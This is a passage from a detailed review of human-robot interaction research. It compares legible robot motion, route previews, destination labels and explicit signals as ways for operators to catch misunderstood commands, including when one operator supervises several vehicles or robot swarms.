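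The counts fit much better if the paper has swapped the labels of two measures. The 11% and 3% would then be the shares of uncorrected trials that contained a robot mistake. This share would be higher for the poor robot mainly because it made three times as many mistakes. People would have missed about 4% of the poor robot's mistakes and 7% of the good robot's, which reverses the published finding. Even that difference disappears when the researchers leave out each person's first eight trials, so the study is weak evidence that a robot's competence affects how many mistakes people miss. On either reading, people caught at least 89% of the mistakes on average while watching an arm sort shapes for an hour.

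The researchers also measured how hard people pushed. With the poor robot, harder pushes were associated with slightly more precise corrections when the motion was predictable (a correlation of 0.18), but hardly at all when it was legible (0.01). Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider predictable motion for a robot that makes many mistakes. Both correlations are weak, so this seems a poor reason to choose one kind of motion over the other.

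### Why clearer motion may have made no difference

Wang and colleagues point out that ten people per group may have been too few to detect an effect. People differ in how long they tolerate a doubtful movement, and each participant saw only one kind of motion, so these differences could easily hide a modest benefit. But the averages show little sign of a benefit, since people corrected the legible arm slightly later than the predictable one, with almost the same share of the path still to go.

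The type of mistake is a better explanation. In half of the mistakes, the arm aimed for a spot just beside the right hole, so its path was nearly identical to a correct one until the last moment. Legible motion could not have exposed these mistakes early. A fairer test would include only wrong-colour mistakes, or at least analyse them separately.

The task also made it easy to wait. Participants knew from the shape's colour which hole was right, and they could compare this with the arm's position at any time. A correction in the last second worked as well as one in the fifth second, since they only had to nudge the arm across to another hole. Participants who recognised the mistake early had no reason to correct it immediately, and waiting gave them a chance to be sure.

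The legible paths may also have been less clear than intended. The researchers produced them by raising the legibility score until it stopped improving, but that score doesn't reliably predict what people infer. They do not report asking participants to name the arm's goal while it moved, so there is no way to tell whether people recognised the goal sooner but waited to correct the arm, or didn't recognise it sooner.

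The null result counts against the assumption that clearer motion automatically brings earlier objections, but it does not prove that legible motion is useless to a supervisor. An operator might see the vehicle's wrong turn at once and still let it drive to the end of the road, because turning back from there takes only a few minutes.

### When people need the goal for their own work

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues measured recognition directly ten years earlier, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each person had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for before they could start gathering.

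Each person did the task three times, once each with legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything, and the researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths they generated. All the motions took the same time, so a faster arm could not make the intended cup obvious sooner. Each round had four orders, and the important one was the third, when the remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

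The researchers timed how long people took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. On the third order, people took 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were by far the slowest with functional motion, and one participant complained that the robot had "tricked" them. On the first order, when the cups stood further apart, legible motion had no advantage because the efficient path was already clear.

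People did not finish the order significantly sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .27). Videos showed that some recognised the cup early and started work, but then lost some of the time they had gained by looking back at the robot to make sure. Even though a mistake would only have meant a wrongly made cup of tea, they wanted more evidence before committing than they had needed to make a guess.

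The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected than the predictable motion. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", although it was less efficient. The researchers then asked 16 other people, who didn't have to infer a goal, to compare videos of the two motions with what they had expected. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. So people who depend on a robot's motion for their own work may forgive its exaggeration or not notice it.

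Dragan and colleagues measured how soon people recognise a robot's goal when waiting would delay their own part of the job. The correction study did not measure this. In Dragan's experiment, though, the robot never reached for a wrong cup, so nobody had to judge its choice or interrupt it. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* therefore shows that legible motion helps people work with a robot that is doing the right thing, as does *Legible Shared Autonomy*, in which people relaxed their steering. Confirmation has to work when the robot is doing the wrong thing, and the experiment that tested this found no benefit from legible motion.

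### What the timing of a correction reveals

A robot can learn from a correction that something is wrong, but not always what the person wanted instead. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, investigated whether the timing of the correction could help the robot infer this. They used data from 120 people who had supervised the same shape-sorting arm and made 3,585 corrections.

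They first trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would step in. For each moment of a planned path, the network used seven features, such as how directly the arm was heading for the right hole, how smoothly it was moving and how legible its path was. It predicted corrections better than a version that used only efficiency, which suggests that people react to more than wasted distance. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, removing efficiency or directness made the predictions worse at several stages of the motion. They do not list legibility among the features whose removal had this effect. Since the legibility score is calculated from path lengths, the other features may have supplied the same information.

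The second step was to work backwards from the correction to the goal:

P(goal | timing, push) ∝ P(timing | goal, planned path)^0.8 × P(push | goal)^0.2

Here "push" means where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. If someone grabs the arm just as it passes the red hole, the timing fits wanting red better than wanting a hole further along. The researchers chose the exponents by trial, giving timing more weight than the push.

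For corrections in the first 90% of the motion, combining timing with the push identified the goal better than either did alone. When the researchers included the last 10%, the combination did worse than the push alone. By then the person was usually holding the gripper close to the right hole, so its position was enough to identify the goal. Timing might be more useful for the vehicle, because its operator presses a button, which doesn't indicate a direction. A press just after a junction suggests that the operator wanted the other road. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the operator pressed the button soon after the turn.

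Few people in these experiments corrected the robot that promptly. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the same data but kept only corrections from the first 90% of the motion. This left 876, so about three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth.

Wang and Fitzgerald's method assumes that a person's opinion of a robot's movement declines steadily until they step in to correct it. The method learns a score that falls from each moment to the next before a correction. A second network used the score's recent history to predict the time left before the correction, with an average error of about one second, and did about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data. However, the network was trained only on movements that someone corrected, so it can estimate when a correction will come, if one is coming.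 It also received the right goal as an input, which a robot that has misunderstood its command would not have.

### How much an uncorrected movement proves

When people let the arm finish without touching it, the arm was usually right. If the labels in the 2025 study are swapped, the chance of a mistake when nobody stepped in fell from 75% to 11% for the poor robot and from 25% to 3% for the good one. If the labels are correct, it fell to 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one. So a person not stepping in can be good evidence that the robot is right, if that person watches the whole movement.

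Implicit confirmation depends on silence near the start of the motion, which is much weaker evidence of agreement than silence to the end. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in one trial out of four, people eventually correct 95% of its mistakes, and a quarter of those corrections come in the first nine tenths of the motion. Ignoring unnecessary corrections, silence up to that point lowers the chance of a mistake only from 25% to 20%, while silence to the end lowers it to less than 2%. A robot that treated early silence as agreement would misread people who had already seen the mistake and were waiting to correct it.

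This matters most when the point of no return comes before the end of the movement. In the shape-sorting task, the last moment to step in was easy to see because the arm was still holding the shape. The operator of a vehicle may not know that the road ahead drops down a bank the vehicle can't climb back up. People who are used to correcting a robot at the last moment will be too late if they misjudge it. A designer could mark the point on the operator's map or have the vehicle slow down before reaching it, but there is no evidence yet on whether this would make people object sooner.

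The participants also had only one robot to watch and no other task, so their performance is probably close to the best a designer can expect. The hallway experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* included distracted people, but they had no robot mistakes to correct.

A robot could ask for some explicit feedback rather than rely on silence. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn from people's reactions, says she found implicit feedback very hard to use by itself. She now combines it with explicit feedback, which people in her experiments give by pressing a "good job" or "bad job" button. An operator who presses "good job" after the vehicle's first turn may still have misread the turn, but the press is at least evidence that someone was there to see it.

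## Previews and legible motion compared when time is short

A preview lets the operator judge a plan before the vehicle moves, whereas a "good job" button collects feedback afterward. The drawbacks of a preview depend mainly on how long people take to check a plan and how often they judge it correctly.

### How long people take to check a preview

In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit the blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions, half of which led to a collision, under three conditions. In the first, a headset drew the arm's future positions over the real table. In the second, a monitor showed the same positions in a 3D model that people could turn with a mouse. In the third, people had no preview, and they watched the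 real arm move and pressed a button to stop it.

| How people checked the motion | Correct judgements | Average time to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preview in a headset | 76% | 11.95 seconds |
| Preview on a monitor | 66% | 19.39 seconds |
| Watching the arm with a stop button | 60% | not comparable |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the other two methods. They were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with the stop button, and they found the monitor harder to use. A preview is therefore not always better than watching the robot. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, so even with the headset people made many mistakes.

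Watching with a stop button is close to what an operator does in implicit confirmation, but the comparison is rough. Everyone used the stop button first, before they had any practice, and the arm's motion was not designed to be legible. The judgment was also harder than the vehicle operator's. People had to look from several sides to see whether the arm would clear a block, whereas an operator might need only a few seconds to see which of two buildings is highlighted on a map.

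The form of a preview also affects how quickly people can understand it. Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation of the arm, but people had to watch it several times, so the researchers switched to a trail of still images. An operator can also take in a route at a glance when it is drawn as a line on a map.

Some previews are slower because they check more. In *SHRIMP* (2026), an interface for programming a two-armed robot, the user copies the scene into a physics simulation, types a task, and runs and edits the plan there before the real robot moves. The simulation can show whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin will fall in or out, which the robot's early movement could not reveal. *ERUPT* (2025) lets a person walk around a virtual robot and place virtual obstacles where its path should not go. Such checks suit a delicate job or one the robot will repeat many times, but would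 be excessive for a short drive to a building.

A display can also take almost no extra time if people use it while they work. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people assembling something alongside a robot bumped into it less often when they had a mixed-reality display, and the job took about as long as without one. But the robot followed a fixed script, so the display could do little to save time.

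### Vibration, words and movement

Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) combined movement with an explicit signal in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*. Their wheeled robot meets a person whose path crosses its own, and one of them has to go first. The robot can show its intent by slowing down or driving on. It can also vibrate a device the person wears, with one long buzz if the robot will go first and three short pulses if it will give way.

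The robot's planner predicts how each combination of movement and message would affect the person over the next three seconds. It scores each combination on the robot's progress, the person's effort and the risk of collision, and subtracts a fixed amount for each message so that the robot doesn't buzz constantly. In simulation, the robot sent a message only when it was unclear who would go first. If the robot started very near the crossing or far from it, the planner relied on movement alone.

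To predict what the person believes, the planner multiplies the evidence from the robot's motion by the evidence from the message. The message counts for less as time passes. If there are two possible intentions and the person has no other evidence, the probability they give to the one in the message is:

P(intention in the message) = (A e^(−t/M) + 1) ÷ (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

Here t is the time since the message, A is its initial strength, and M sets how slowly it fades. If A is 18, an illustrative value, the probability starts at 0.95, falls to 0.77 when t is twice M, and eventually returns to 0.5. This fading makes sense for messages about who goes first, since the robot may change its intention within seconds. A destination stays the same for the whole trip, so a message about it should stay on the screen.

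Twelve people tested the system. They crossed the robot's path 20 times in each of three conditions, and the researchers analysed the last ten. They also had to solve arithmetic problems, so that they would not attend only to the robot.

| Robot's signals | Person passed in front when the robot meant to give way | Person passed in front when it did not | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned motion and vibration | 94% | 11% | 6.58 |
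| Planned motion only | 72% | 50% | 4.58 |
| Ordinary collision avoidance | 33% | 55% | 3.33 |

Planned motion worked fairly well when the robot meant to give way, because people could see it slow down early. When the robot meant to go first, people who could rely only on its motion passed in front of it half the time. A robot that keeps driving may intend to go first, or it may not have slowed down yet. The vibration removed this ambiguity.

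The study was small, and a legibility planner could have produced better motion for the robot. Che and colleagues also noticed that the robot sometimes failed to slow down for timid people who hung back, so those people never saw the signal that it would give way. The vibration also had an advantage because it had only two meanings and the participants had practised both.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared more kinds of signal. They showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. The robot followed the same path in every version of a scene, but in some versions it also leaned or crouched, showed lights, displayed text or spoke.

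With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time. Body movement raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Adding body movement to an explicit signal did not make people more accurate.

The text had an advantage because it was sometimes almost identical to the right answer. Someone who has just read "TURNING LEFT" does not have to infer much before choosing "Turn Left", which is also the practical reason for using words. But the videos made the display large and easy to see, and Cohen and colleagues warn that this kind of test may overstate how well explicit signals work. They also had not optimised the body movements for legibility.

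The confidence ratings are worrying for implicit confirmation. People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although they were nearly always wrong. With body movement, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2. An operator may therefore feel sure about where a vehicle is going when they have learned very little from its motion, and see no reason to object.

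Neither study compared legible motion with a route preview. No published experiment appears to have made that comparison for an uncrewed vehicle, though the literature on operators who supervise vehicles through map displays is large and may contain one.

In the nearest test, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues designed several ways to show a drone's intentions in a headset. Several of these designs made people significantly more efficient at a shared task than when they could see only which way the drone was facing. According to Wei's slides on the study, 60 people were divided evenly between four designs and a comparison group that wore the headset without the graphics, so the headset itself can't explain the difference. But the comparison drone did not exaggerate its flight path, so the study doesn't show whether graphics work better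 than legible motion.

### Planners that choose between a message and a movement

A robot that can do both needs some way to decide when a message is worth sending. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, treat this as a choice between explaining a surprising plan and following a less efficient one that the person already expects. Their planner looks for the lowest value of:

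length of the explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

The plan must also be the best available according to what the person believes after hearing the explanation. Suppose the vehicle knows about a new road that would save three minutes, but the operator doesn't. Telling the operator about the road counts as one unit of explanation. If α is 0.5 per minute, the three-minute delay on the old road counts as 1.5, so the vehicle sends the message and takes the new road. If α is 0.2, the delay counts as only 0.6, so the vehicle takes the old road without saying anything.

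Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot in a collapsed building, or a rover on Mars, might choose to act as people expect because it can send little data. Their formula does not include the effort of reading the message, which may matter more than bandwidth to an operator who is short of time.

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treat messages as actions in the robot's plan. In their example, a commander outside a damaged building has an old map and is wrong about which corridors are open. The robot can send two corrections and take its best route, or send nothing and clear the rubble from a passage the commander knows about. Physical actions can also change what the person believes, so the robot can skip a message if it is about to demonstrate the same thing.

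Both planners need information about what the person believes, which is a serious obstacle to using them to confirm a command. If the robot had information showing that the operator had a different goal in mind, it would already have detected the misunderstanding. The planners can help the vehicle explain an odd route to the right building, but they can't help it detect that it has the wrong building.

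In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a robot and a person carry a table together, and the robot's goal is to turn it a particular way. The robot can start turning the table or say, "Let's rotate the table clockwise." Because the person's response is uncertain, the planner estimates how likely this person is to follow a movement and how likely they are to follow a command, and updates both estimates as the two work together.

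In an online experiment, everyone switched to the robot's strategy when it could give commands, compared with 60% when it could only move. When the robot said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task," it was less persuasive, because many people doubted it was telling the truth. The experiment aimed to change people's minds, whereas confirmation should make it easy for them to disagree. Still, the result suggests that a vehicle should name its destination, which the operator can check, rather than just say that it has understood.

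### A timing comparison with assumed numbers

Without a direct experiment, a rough calculation can at least show what the choice depends on. All the numbers here are assumptions. A task takes 60 seconds by the most efficient route, and legible motion adds 10%, or 6 seconds. (The arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* took 12% longer.) If the vehicle has the wrong goal, the operator takes 17 seconds to recognise this and stop it, and the vehicle takes another 17 to return. If p is the share of commands it misinterprets, then:

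average extra time with legible motion = 6 + p × (17 + 17)

Legible motion delays the vehicle by 9.4 seconds on average if the vehicle misinterprets 10% of commands, and by 16.2 seconds if it misinterprets 30%. A preview saves time if its delay is shorter than that of legible motion. A five-second look at a map would save time at either error rate. A check that took 12 seconds, like the one in Rosen and colleagues' headset, would be slower than legible motion at 10% but faster at 30%. Any preview shorter than 6 seconds saves time even if the vehicle never misinterprets a command, because legible motion slows down every trip.

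The comparison also depends on the length of the trip. If legible motion always added 10%, a ten-minute trip would take a minute longer, while the operator could probably check a previewed destination as quickly as on a short one. A planner could reduce the delay by exaggerating the motion only near where the routes divide.

A third option is to take the efficient route with no preview and let the operator object when the mistake becomes clear. Exaggeration saves time over this only if operators stop the vehicle much sooner. Stopping it one second sooner saves two seconds, one on the way out and one on the way back, but only on trips with a mistake. To offset the 6 seconds that exaggeration adds to every trip, operators would have to stop the vehicle 30 seconds sooner at an error rate of 10%, or 10 seconds sooner at 30%. A 30-second gain seems unlikely on a one-minute trip, especially since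 people who supervised the shape-sorting arm did not correct it any sooner when its motion was legible.

The calculation assumes that operators catch every mistake, and it leaves out the second preview they need after correcting one. Suppose they miss one mistake in ten with either method, and each miss adds a 120-second drive to the wrong building and back.

| Method | Extra seconds, 10% wrong | Extra seconds, 30% wrong | With misses and second previews, 10% wrong | With misses and second previews, 30% wrong |
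|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | 9.4 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 18.8 |
| 5-second preview | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 12-second preview | 12.0 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 19.2 |

The five-second preview is still clearly better than legible motion, but the 12-second preview is no longer better at a 30% error rate. This comparison assumes that people miss equally many mistakes with both methods, which may favor legible motion. If operators caught only 66% of mistakes from the motion, as in the earlier example, the time lost with legible motion at a 10% error rate would rise to 12.3 seconds.

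The table also leaves out any harm the vehicle does before it stops. If one wrong start in a hundred caused damage that took an hour to fix, the average time lost per wrong start would rise from 34 seconds to 70. A preview prevents this damage whenever the operator catches the mistake.

The 17 seconds is also a simplification, because Wang and colleagues found that people's first corrections came at many different points in the movement. The preview's delay will vary too. If a busy operator takes half a minute to look at the screen, a five-second preview delays the vehicle by 35 seconds. With legible motion, the vehicle could have started without waiting, but nobody would have been watching, so a mistake might have gone unnoticed.

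### A label, a reversible start and an occasional preview

Most of the time lost to a preview comes from making the vehicle wait, so the simplest improvement is to show the destination as the vehicle sets off. Suppose the words "pump house" appear on the operator's screen at the start. If that is the wrong destination, the operator reads the label and stops the vehicle within four seconds, and it takes another four to return. At an error rate of 10%, the average time lost is 0.8 seconds, or 1.9 seconds if the operator misses one mistake in ten. These numbers are also assumed, but the label would have to perform much worse than this to lose more time than either method in the table.

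*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) gives a way to measure how well a label distinguishes the chosen building from the alternatives:

information = log P(statement | robot's plan) − log (average P(statement) over the plans the person thinks possible)

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the vehicle is going to the warehouse and a 10% chance that it is going to the pump house. The label "the building by the bridge" describes both, so it scores zero. "Warehouse" scores only 0.11, because the operator expected it. "Pump house" scores 2.30. A label that names the destination therefore gives the operator the most information when the vehicle has misunderstood.

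A short label is probably enough. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, showed people clips of robots handling cloth and tested whether they could put the clips in order and say what the robot intended. People averaged 7.19 out of 8 with short captions, 6.63 with no captions and 5.75 with detailed ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and only ten people had the short captions throughout, so the evidence is weak.

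*Legible Shared Autonomy* reasonably objects that separate displays divide a person's attention between the task and the screen. An operator watching the vehicle directly might do better with a spoken label, while one watching through its camera could see the label on the camera feed.

A label shown at the start protects the operator only if the vehicle can undo its first movements. The planner should prefer a route that begins with a reversible leg, such as a flat road with room to turn, and put off any steep bank or locked gate until the operator has had time to object. Spoken corrections can take effect quickly. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot that helps people with tasks such as feeding and bathing changed its motion an average of 1.7 seconds after they finished speaking. Saying "no, the warehouse" could redirect a vehicle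 almost as fast, although finding a new route over rough ground might take longer.

That leaves the full preview for ambiguous commands, where the vehicle can highlight both buildings and ask which one is meant, and for steps it can't undo. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a team previewing such a step in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots. Their humanoid had to climb out of a car, and a fall would have lost them the competition, so they inspected a preview of its next motions before letting it move.

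If the warehouse is missing from its map, the vehicle will set off for the pump house without requesting confirmation, but the operator can still see "pump house" on the label and stop it. The vehicle should therefore show a label on every trip, even when its software rates the destination as certain. A label could also prevent some needless stops by showing the operator that a vehicle on a strange detour is still going to the right place. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators of an automated vehicle.

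The operator still has a reason to watch the vehicle move. If someone had swapped the two names on its map, the label would read "warehouse" while the vehicle turned left towards the pump house. Che and colleagues' model predicts that people will believe a message at first, then begin to doubt it as the robot's motion contradicts it. But in Cohen and colleagues' videos, people were no less confident with conflicting signals than with no signal, so an operator who has read the right word may not look closely at the turn.

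## One operator watching many robots

An operator with one vehicle can read its label and then check that it turns the right way, but may not have time to do both for a dozen vehicles setting off together. The old baseline for military drones was at least one operator per vehicle. *GURU* (2026), which describes software for supervising teams of aircraft, recounts two programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that moved away from that baseline. In one, a single mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. The other considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

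Robots in such a team may share one command and move as a group, or each may have its own. Watching a group is quite different from watching twelve separate vehicles, and a group can make a mistake that a single robot can't.

### Where a group is going and how it arranges itself

*Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems* (Capelli, Santos and Sabattini, 2024) defines legibility for a group of robots in two parts. An observer should be able to tell the group's spatial goal, which is the overall direction it is moving in, and its coordination objective, which is how the robots are arranging themselves relative to one another. Both matter because fifteen small robots sent to search a field could drive to the right field but clump in the middle when the operator wanted them to spread out.

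They tested three coordination objectives that roboticists commonly use as building blocks. In consensus, the robots gather at one point because each keeps moving towards its neighbours:

velocity = κ × sum over neighbours of (neighbour's position − own position)

Here κ sets how strongly the robot responds. In formation, the robots take up a shape. The rule is similar, but each neighbour's term now has a weight:

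weight = (actual distance − desired distance) ÷ actual distance

If a neighbour is 6 metres away and should be 4 metres away, its weight is 1/3 and the robot moves closer. At 3 metres, the weight is −1/3 and the robot backs away. In coverage, the robots spread out over an area. Each robot covers the points nearer to it than to any other robot and moves towards the centre of that region, with important points counting for more.

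Twenty-one students and researchers watched these behaviours in a virtual-reality headset, from a fixed spot in an open space about the size of a tennis court. A group of 5 or 15 robots took 60 seconds to reach one of several coloured cubes. People named the right cube in 166 of 168 trials. In a second round they also had to name the coordination objective. They got it right in 86 of 126 trials (68%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

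People recognised consensus in 37 of 42 trials, coverage in 28 and formation in 21. (The paper prints 18 for coverage, but its totals require 28.) From standing height, a pentagon of robots looks like a loose scatter, though formation is probably the easiest to recognise from above. People were also right more often when there were more robots, in 50 of 63 trials with fifteen and 36 of 63 with five.

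The near-perfect score for spatial goals is less impressive because people could wait until they were sure before answering. They typically took 12 to 17 seconds, and about 25 seconds for a formation of five, which was slow to take shape. By then the robots were between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the trip. Capelli and colleagues did not compare motion with explicit signals, and they say they cannot tell which works better.

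### Straight paths for groups

All the groups in that experiment moved in straight lines towards their goals, because earlier work had found that straight paths conveyed a group's goal best. In *Communication Through Motion* (2019), by Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini, 15 people watched three groups of 20 robots at once and tried to work out where each group was going. On average, they got 1.47 of the three goals right when the groups took straight paths and 0.35 when the groups took arcs. Guessing at random among the seven possible goals would have averaged 0.43, so people seem to have learned nothing from the arcs.

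This result is weaker evidence against exaggeration, which helps single robots, than it seems, because each arc bent left or right at random and was as likely to lean towards a wrong goal as away from one. The experimenters also never used the two outermost goals, so every group was heading for a goal with neighbours on both sides, the case in which Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also favours the direct path. A group heading for the end of a row might still benefit from exaggeration, but neither experiment tested this. The straight and curved paths also differed in how the robots sped up and slowed down, so shape may not account for the whole difference.

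When people got all three goals right, they took about 43 seconds, roughly three times as long as people needed for one group in the later experiment. This would be expected if people read the groups one after another, and it suggests that an operator cannot take in several groups at once. However, the two experiments differed in several ways, so the threefold difference may be partly coincidence.

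### Motion that a glance can read

An operator who watches groups of robots one at a time will miss the start of most movements, the part the legibility score weights most heavily. *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion* (Kim and Follmer, 2021) therefore introduced a second measure, glanceability, for how well an observer can predict the robots' intent before paying deliberate attention to them. A glanceable movement can be understood from a brief look at any moment.

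A path that makes the goal clear to an observer who watches from the start can leave it unclear to one who only glances. In the earlier example with goals at (3,4) and (−3,4), suppose the robot swings out through (4,2) before turning back to the right-hand goal. When it is one unit past the turn, an observer who has watched from the start gives that goal a probability above 0.99. An observer who sees only that one unit sees the robot moving left, and the same formula gives the right-hand goal 0.59. On the direct path, a one-unit look starting at the same height (y = 2) gives it 0.79.

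Kim and Follmer found that legible motion based on the group's trajectory was the most effective kind for glanceability, even though by this calculation exaggeration should be hard to read at a glance. The calculation leaves out the robot's position, which people also use. A robot far to the right is probably going right, whichever way it is pointing.

Collective behaviour gave the best results for ordinary legibility. Capelli and colleagues report that the clearest version was rendezvous, in which the robots converge as they do in consensus. Converging robots would suit an operator who can watch one group from the start, but the route probably matters more if the operator keeps looking away. Participants saw the robots from above on an ordinary screen, much as an operator would on a map.

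### Predicting a group that is out of sight

A map is rarely up to date, so the operator must also estimate where the robots are between updates. In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues (2023), from the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command Soldier Center and Tufts University, studied how well people do this. Twenty-four people watched a small group of triangles cross a screen until something hid the group, then clicked to show where and when they expected it to be. The group moved in a line, an arc or a wave, either in lockstep or behind a leader.

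People underestimated the time, and they were less accurate about position when the path was complex. It hardly mattered whether the triangles had a leader. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* describes an earlier experiment in which apparent heading biased people's judgements of where the centre of a stationary group was. A map should therefore show how old each position is.

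People manage many robots better when they can treat them as a single group. According to a Mobility Engineering Tech article on the Army research, people can follow only about three to five separate moving objects at once, but they perceive larger groups as an ensemble and can quickly judge its average position and motion. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues go further and propose that the state of the whole group is the fundamental thing people perceive in certain swarms.

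The operator's map can be simplified. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* describes an experiment in which operators who saw only a swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted the swarm's future state as accurately as operators who saw every robot. Operators who saw only a few leaders predicted it less accurately.

However, an average is a poor way to find one robot that has misinterpreted a command. If one vehicle in a group of twelve strays 40 metres to the side, the average position moves by only 3.3 metres. The ellipse would stretch, but the operator might attribute that to rough ground. The summary is useful for checking a command the whole group shares, but the operator still needs a way to see individual robots.

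### Scale and delay on a map

Legible motion depends on differences in movement that can easily be too small to see on a map. Suppose the operator's map shows two kilometres across 1,000 pixels, so that an icon 20 pixels wide covers 40 metres of ground. If a vehicle swings 3 metres wide to signal its goal, its icon moves 1.5 pixels, which is too little for the operator to notice.

Even a wrong turn takes time to show on the screen. If two roads leave a junction 60 degrees apart, a vehicle has to drive 40 metres before it is a full icon's width from where it would have been on the other road. At 3 metres per second, this takes 13 seconds. If positions arrive every five seconds, the operator may not see the difference until 18 seconds after the turn. Zooming in would help with this vehicle but would push the other eleven off the screen. Operators often have to look in several places anyway.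 *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many interfaces for controlling several drones spread the information over camera feeds, panels of readings and a flat map.

A map makes it easier to show a vehicle's goal. Any link that can send the vehicle's position can also send its destination, which is only another pair of coordinates, and the software can draw a line between the two. A remote operator therefore has little reason to rely on the shape of the path to identify the goal, but the icon's movement is still useful for checking that the vehicle is heading where the line shows.

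Motion is more useful when the link is down and someone nearby can see the robots. In *Motion-based communication for robotic swarms in exploration missions*, Boucher, Stower and colleagues (2023) designed nine motions that a swarm could use to send messages to its operator, and showed them to 98 people online. The messages included low batteries, broken communication and "intervention required", and some of them appear in *Animation-based swarm expressive motion study*. Some motions conveyed their messages better than others.

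A signal that works on one machine may not work on another. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same code on tabletop robots, flying robots and robots the size of a person, in public performances. When the robots chased one another in a circle, the tabletop robots completed a lap in about 8 seconds and the flying ones in about 100. In 54 questionnaires, audience members found it easier to see meaning in the tabletop robots' movements and thought them less hostile than the others. The robots also differed in sound, costume and staging, and nobody asked the audience to infer a goal, so we can't tell from this study how much of the difference came from the motion. A designer would still be wise to test a signal on the machine that will use it.

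### Twelve vehicles and fifteen seconds

When every vehicle has its own command, the operator loses the benefit of seeing the group as a whole. Suppose an operator sends twelve vehicles to twelve different buildings, and they all start at once. The operator has 15 seconds to correct a wrong start before the vehicle has gone too far to turn round easily, and needs 2 seconds to check each vehicle. These numbers are assumed, like those in the preview timing calculation.

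Checking all twelve takes 24 seconds, but the operator can check only seven before the 15 seconds are up. If the order is random, a vehicle that has misunderstood has a 58% chance of being among those seven. If the motion gives no useful information for the first 5 seconds, the operator can check only five in time, and the chance falls to 42%.

The chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of robots. If the software misinterprets one command in ten, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the twelve vehicles is going to the wrong place.

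Researchers often use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can control. In its simplest form it divides the time a robot can work before it needs attention by the time the attention takes:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

If each vehicle needs a 2-second check once a minute, fan-out is 30, meaning one operator can look after 30 vehicles on average. Fan-out assumes that the checks are spread out over time. If twelve vehicles leave together, the operator can't check them all in the few seconds when they need it.

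Operators won't check vehicles in random order. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) reports 20 trials with a swarm of robots that ran a cloakroom. People's trust depended mainly on performance and reliability, while the style of motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed. An operator may reasonably skip vehicles with a good record, but even a vehicle with a perfect record can receive an ambiguous command.

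### Staggered starts

The simplest remedy is to stagger the vehicles' starts. With the 5-second wait for clear motion, five vehicles could leave at once and the other seven could follow at 2-second intervals. The operator would finish looking at each vehicle just before its 15 seconds ran out, and the average delay would be 4.7 seconds per vehicle. If the operator approved a preview for each vehicle in turn, at 2 seconds each, the average delay would be 13 seconds.

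This schedule has no slack, so if the operator spends four seconds correcting a mistake, every later check is four seconds late. The software should therefore hold back the vehicles that haven't left yet. It should also highlight which vehicle to look at next, because an operator who checks them in a different order loses the benefit of the schedule.

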